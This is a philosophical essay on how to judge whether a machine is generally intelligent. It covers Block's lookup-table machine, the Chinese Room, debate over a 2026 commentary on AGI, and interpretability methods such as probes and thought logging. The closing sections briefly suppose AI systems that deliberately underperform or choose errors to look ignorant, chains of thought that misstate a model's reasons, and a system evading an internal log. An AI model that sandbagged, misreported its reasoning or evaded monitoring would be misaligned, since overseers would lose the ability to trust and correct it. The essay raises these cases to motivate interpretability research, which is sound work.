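The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could answer every question sensibly and still have no intelligence at all. That possibility is a more basic reason to examine an AI system's inner workings than investigators' usual fear that it is hiding something.

### A machine that looks everything up

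Suppose a judge can type any of 1,000 remarks at each turn of a 20-turn conversation. Beforehand, programmers write a sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then to each of the 1,000 remarks that might come next, and so on to the end. Block suggests that they write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give, so that the machine has a consistent personality. During the conversation, the machine only has to look up the judge's remarks so far in its table and print the stored reply.

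The table needs 1,000 entries for the first turn, a million for the second and 10⁶⁰ for the twentieth. With all these entries, the machine would reply sensibly whatever the judge said. Yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because it only searches the table and copies replies that its programmers thought of, including any clever puns.

Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves and plays them against the other. Because he read about this method in a comic book, his brilliant moves are not evidence of his own intelligence.

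Block thinks the table machine is unintelligent because it processes information in only the most elementary way. It would be just as unintelligent, in his view, if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without programmers. But if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents.

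Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system, a view he calls psychologism. Two systems might respond identically to everything anyone could say to them, even though only one is intelligent. He rules out only some kinds of processing, such as looking up every reply, and would accept Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

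The same trick would, in principle, work on the test of action. A robot's cameras can distinguish only a finite number of pictures, so programmers could store a movement for every possible sequence of them. This table would grow even faster than the one for conversation. A camera with just 100 dots, each black or white, can produce about 10³⁰ pictures, so a sequence of two pictures has about as many possibilities as the 20-turn conversation.

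### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

A table with 10⁶⁰ entries would need the atoms of several hundred suns, even if each entry took only one atom. Block's own rough estimate for an hour of ordinary English is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

Block replies that he is attacking a definition, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the table machine. If intelligence were just the capacity to respond sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a five-sided square. We can describe the table machine without contradiction, so the definition is wrong.

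*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) reports an answer by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot. They hold that Turing never offered a definition of thinking, and claimed only that a machine that did well in his game in the actual world would be thinking. A machine that can't exist in the actual world is therefore not a counterexample to his claim.

The table therefore shows that sensible conversation is not a criterion of intelligence, but it barely weakens such conversation as evidence. The likelihood ratio depends on how often unintelligent systems really pass, and no table of this size will ever take a test. A program that fits on a real computer can't hold 10⁶⁰ replies, so if it handles long and unpredictable conversations, it must be producing most of its replies without looking them up. McDermott mentions a related proposal by David Dowe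 and Alan Hájek to require any machine that takes Turing's test to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress what it knows.

Smaller machines can fool people too. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist, looked for key words. If someone typed a sentence about their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block suggests that a modest table combined with such tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and ramble. This is plausible in a short, friendly chat, but an expert looking for weaknesses would soon ask about something that neither the table nor the tricks covered.

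Block also imagines a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. The computer need not grow as the conversation gets longer, so a limit on size might not exclude it. He thinks it would be unintelligent too, but admits his argument for this is incomplete. The conclusion is less obvious than it is for the table, because the calculation would follow everything that happens in your brain while you think.

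McDermott doubts that even the table is obviously unintelligent. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a person's mind. Programmers often make software faster by replacing a calculation with its stored result, and an automatic procedure could in principle keep doing this until only a table remained. McDermott asks why, if the original program was intelligent, the optimised version should not be. Block could reply that the table merely stores the results of thinking, as a printed table of logarithms stores the results of arithmetic. But McDermott concludes only that nobody can dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand.

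*Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. An observer could catch the machine without looking inside it because, as McDermott points out, the trick needs a fixed time limit and judges who can't compare notes. Two judges who typed the same remarks might get the same replies word for word, and a machine built for twenty remarks wouldn't reply to the twenty-first. Block answers the objection about time by saying that people can't converse for ever either, since they die.

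### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back excellent answers in Chinese, without understanding the questions or the answers. He argued that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

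Searle's argument applies to many more systems than Block's, which excludes only those whose processing is too crude. Searle's rulebook can be as sophisticated as any program ever written, so if his argument works, it applies to all of them.

The best-known objection is the systems reply. Searle is only one part of the system, which also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole might understand Chinese although he doesn't, just as a person understands English although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Defenders say that his head would then contain a second system, which does understand it. McDermott similarly argues against Block that we should compare a person with the whole table, not with the simple program that searches it.

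Block reports the philosopher William Lycan's warning about such examples. If you were the size of a molecule inside someone's brain, you would see molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they could add up to an experience. The parts of a system are therefore a poor guide to what the whole can do. Block agrees that such intuitions are easy to manipulate, and he believes some systems made of people shuffling symbols would be intelligent.

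Searle's argument is also about understanding. If the room could learn, reason and solve unfamiliar problems, it would have general intelligence by the definition used here, unless reasoning requires understanding, which Searle's example doesn't establish.

### From a few trials to a general ability

No examiner can try a system on every task, so a claim that it has general intelligence always goes beyond the evidence. Suppose a system succeeds at all 100 tasks that an examiner drew at random from a list of 10,000. If it could do fewer than 97% of the tasks on the list, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding at all 100. The examiner can therefore be fairly confident that it can do nearly all of the 9,900 tasks it hasn't tried.

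This reasoning applies only to the tasks on the list. If they are all office work, the result is no guide to whether the system could plan an expedition. Nobody can draw a random sample of all possible tasks, because there is no list of them.

To go further, the examiner has to ask what best explains the successes. If a system copes with many kinds of task that its makers never had in mind, an ability to learn and reason is probably a better explanation than separate preparation for each one. Physicists make a similar inference when they conclude that all bodies attract one another after studying only some of them. The examiner also has to rule out other explanations, such as leaked answers or help from people.

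"Unlimited tasks" is too strict a requirement because no finite being could achieve every goal in every environment, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Most human plans would fail at once in the deep sea or at the centre of a star. Anyone who calls a system general should therefore say what range of tasks they mean.

### Has enough evidence accumulated?

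In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that present systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their argument that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates, and they think the same should apply to machines.

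Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego describes Chen and colleagues' three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues held that leading language models had already reached the first two.

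They also answered several objections. One was that language models don't set their own goals. They replied that the Oracle of Delphi would still count as intelligent if it gave accurate answers but spoke only when asked. Another was that the models have no bodies, and they replied that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

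Many of the replies on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, were critical. Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough lookup table could do any task that involves only typing, so the right output can't be sufficient for intelligence. When we judge that a person understands something, we also know that the person has a human brain and isn't reading the answer off a phone. He said that taking this into account is good reasoning, not bias. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that many people make convincing imitations.

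Maudlin is right that the same answer can be strong evidence of intelligence when it comes from a person and weak evidence when it comes from a program trained on millions of similar answers. But this is a reason to choose tests that an imitation would fail, and some later evidence comes from such tests, including the private games that GPT-6 Astra learned to play. He also wrote that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

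Other critics objected to how the commentary used its own definition. Daniel Story noted that people's cognitive abilities include controlling their bodies, so if general intelligence means doing almost everything people can do, a disembodied alien would lack it. Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body human-centred, but their definition is human-centred too. Will Conner thought that a generally intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. He added that a brain in a vat might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent.

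*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticises the commentary's question more than its argument. It objects that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The two terms can differ in meaning, because many people use "AGI" to mean human-level performance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that apes presumably have general intelligence too, although they are bad at spelling.

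The physicist David Deutsch denies that anyone can test for AGI the way they test software. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says we know people are general intelligences by telling their story. He believes human thinking is mainly choosing motivations, not turning them into actions.

Deutsch still accepts some behaviour as evidence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him to imagine a future model that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum physics, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. He and Chen and colleagues therefore disagree more about which behaviour counts than about whether any does. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts would not meet his standard, because the company gave the model its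 problems. Even if a model chose its own problem, it could make up its reasons afterwards, so an examiner would have to check that they were true.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they see no single scale for it. They therefore reject the question of how far up the scale a machine has climbed, which many of these arguments take for granted. Anyone can score a system on each kind of task, weight the kinds and add up the results, but someone else could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different total.

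Astra, for example, beat the human baseline in unfamiliar games but usually did worse than freelancers on freelance jobs. Whether it is more or less intelligent than a competent freelancer depends on how much weight each kind of task is given.

They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect that of AI to be "strange", with superhuman skills alongside mistakes that hardly any person would make. Their example is programs that label pictures, which can give a picture a wildly wrong label after a change too small for people to see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs respond consistently to features of the picture that people can't see, which counts against critics who take the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. People also make mistakes when they see optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

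One bizarre failure or one high score on an IQ test is therefore only weak evidence about whether a system has general intelligence. It still makes sense to gather many kinds of evidence, as Chen and colleagues recommend, but a simple yes or no is less informative. Some comparisons are possible without deciding how much weight to give each ability. If one system can do everything that another can and more, its intelligence is more general on any reasonable scale. This seldom helps us compare AI systems with people, since each can usually do something that the other can't.

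### Intelligence that nobody recognises

A system might also have general intelligence but fail both tests because it does not use that intelligence. Block distinguishes the capacity to respond sensibly from the disposition to do so. A paralysed person has the capacity without the disposition, as does a machine that believes it could lose something by acting intelligently. Either could pass the tests later if the paralysis ended or the machine changed its mind.

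An intelligence that people could not recognise whatever it did is a harder case. The LessWrong poster claimed that it would be "empirically meaningless" to talk about intelligence beyond our ability to recognise it. Whether that is right depends on whose ability we mean and at what time.

If the poster meant what people can recognise now, the claim is false, just as it is false that people have no blood group until someone tests their blood.

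If the poster meant what any possible observer could ever recognise, the claim is much more plausible. It is hard to see how a mind that made no detectable difference to anything would differ from no mind at all. But people can't use this version to show that a particular machine lacks intelligence, because their own failure to recognise it doesn't show that every possible observer would fail too. This version also allows for a mind that other beings could recognise but humans never could.

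### Could a mind be beyond our understanding?

Davidson argued that we can't make sense of such a mind. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he attacked the popular idea that different peoples, or different species, might organise their experience with concepts so unlike ours that we could never translate what they said. His main argument was roughly this:

1. If a creature has a system of concepts that we can't grasp, it has a language that we can't translate.
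2. To count as describing the world at all, the sentences of that language would have to be largely true.
3. Our best understanding of truth in a language comes from T-sentences, which state in our own words when each of its sentences is true.
4. So we have no clear idea of a language that is largely true but that we can't translate.

Davidson also denied that we could find even a large part of a speaker's concepts wholly alien. He reasoned from the principle of charity that an interpreter can identify a disagreement with a speaker only if the two agree about much else.

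The philosopher Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some people already live alongside minds that can understand more than theirs can. Someone with the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old can't understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. If everyone were like that, nobody could express those equations, but electricity would behave the same way. Beings might exist who understand things we never could, just as other adults understand things those people can't. A philosopher with a mental age of nine could use Davidson's argument to conclude that beings with greater understanding were impossible, and would be wrong.

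Nagel's reply is persuasive, because the limits of what we can translate are facts about us. But his example shows that people can recognise an intelligence without fully understanding it. A nine-year-old can't follow the equations, but can see that the adult who uses them to build a radio knows something, and can talk to the adult about everyday things. A mind that humans could never recognise would need to have almost nothing in common with ours, so it would be much stranger to us than Nagel's adults are to a nine-year-old.

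Today's chatbots are poor candidates for such a mind because they learned from what people wrote. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi has suggested that a language model nevertheless builds a self-contained world of its own, without referring to ours. Denson's *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* draws on Davidson to question whether a separate world makes sense, and argues that a model's words are about the same world as our words.

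### What problem-solvers might share

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1985) gave two reasons to expect that even aliens would have something in common with us. First, he argued that all problem-solvers have limited space, time and materials, so they need ways to represent objects, causes and goals, and to break hard problems into easier ones. Second, he thought that some ideas are so much simpler than any alternative that every developing mind will come across them.

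His evidence for this included an experiment on Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow a short list of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the few thousand simplest ones. Most of them stopped, erased their data or repeated the same steps for ever. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols one longer, which is a way of counting. Minsky inferred that any mind that develops by trying out simple processes will find arithmetic long before it finds an alternative.

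A slightly different arithmetic is hard to imagine. If 139 and 145 were the same number, their difference, 6, would equal 0. Then 4 + 5 would be 3, and nobody could use such numbers to keep track of sheep.

Minsky called his own arguments "very weak". A few thousand of the simplest machines are a poor sample of complicated minds, so the experiment is much better evidence that different minds would share arithmetic than that they would share goals or interests. He also assumed that the aliens would want to cooperate, and conceded that we might be unable to communicate with beings who had evolved far beyond us.

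Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be stranger than any animal, because it has a different architecture and did not evolve to find food or mates. They warn that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily we may miss what it is doing. Their view is compatible with Minsky's. Birds and aeroplanes both need wings because they fly through the same air, but they work differently and fail in different ways. An observer looking for an unfamiliar intelligence would do well to start with problems that anything with limited time and materials has to solve.

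### Looking inside

An observer who can't settle the matter from a machine's words or actions can examine its internal states. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers try to identify a system's propositional attitudes, which are relations to a proposition such as believing it, wanting it to be true or considering it 50% likely.

If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a machine, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", so researchers need to find the whole proposition. They also need to know whether that proposition is a goal or a prediction.

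Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of winning, then the goal of making that move. Davidson's radical interpreter had only behaviour as evidence, but researchers studying an AI system can know nearly everything about its computations, which nobody can say of a human brain.

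In one of the experiments Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. They then trained probes, small programs that read the network's internal activity, to tell what was on each square. When they altered the activity to represent a white piece instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network used the information. But the researchers needed a separate probe for each proposition, and could train the probes only because they already knew where the pieces were.

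Other methods need less supervision but reveal less. Researchers at Anthropic split the activity of their model Claude 3 Sonnet into as many as 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. The researchers used Claude itself to interpret the features, and just under half seemed interpretable. The features mostly correspond to concepts, not whole propositions, and it is unclear how to find goals or probabilities among them. A model's written chain of thought does consist of propositions, but it often misstates the model's reasons or leaves out important ones.

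Even partial methods of inspecting a machine's internals could correct some mistakes of the other two tests. Someone who inspected Block's machine would find a stored reply for every conversation and no sign that it worked out its answers. If a machine kept naming the wrong box, a probe might show that it represented where the coin really was. This would expose a machine that had chosen its errors carefully enough to look ignorant.

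Inspecting a system's internal states can't provide a criterion of general intelligence, though. Chalmers allows that even a thermostat has, in a broad sense, a goal and a representation of the temperature, so finding such states doesn't prove intelligence. No complete theory explains what makes an internal state a belief about one thing rather than another, and on many theories the answer depends partly on the system's surroundings. A sophisticated system might also find ways to evade the log.

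Chalmers admits that a system may have attitudes to propositions that our language can't express, and that recording them might require new notation. The probes for Othello worked because people understand the game and could check what was on the board. Researchers would have no such check for a mind whose thoughts nobody could translate, and might see complicated activity without knowing what it was about.
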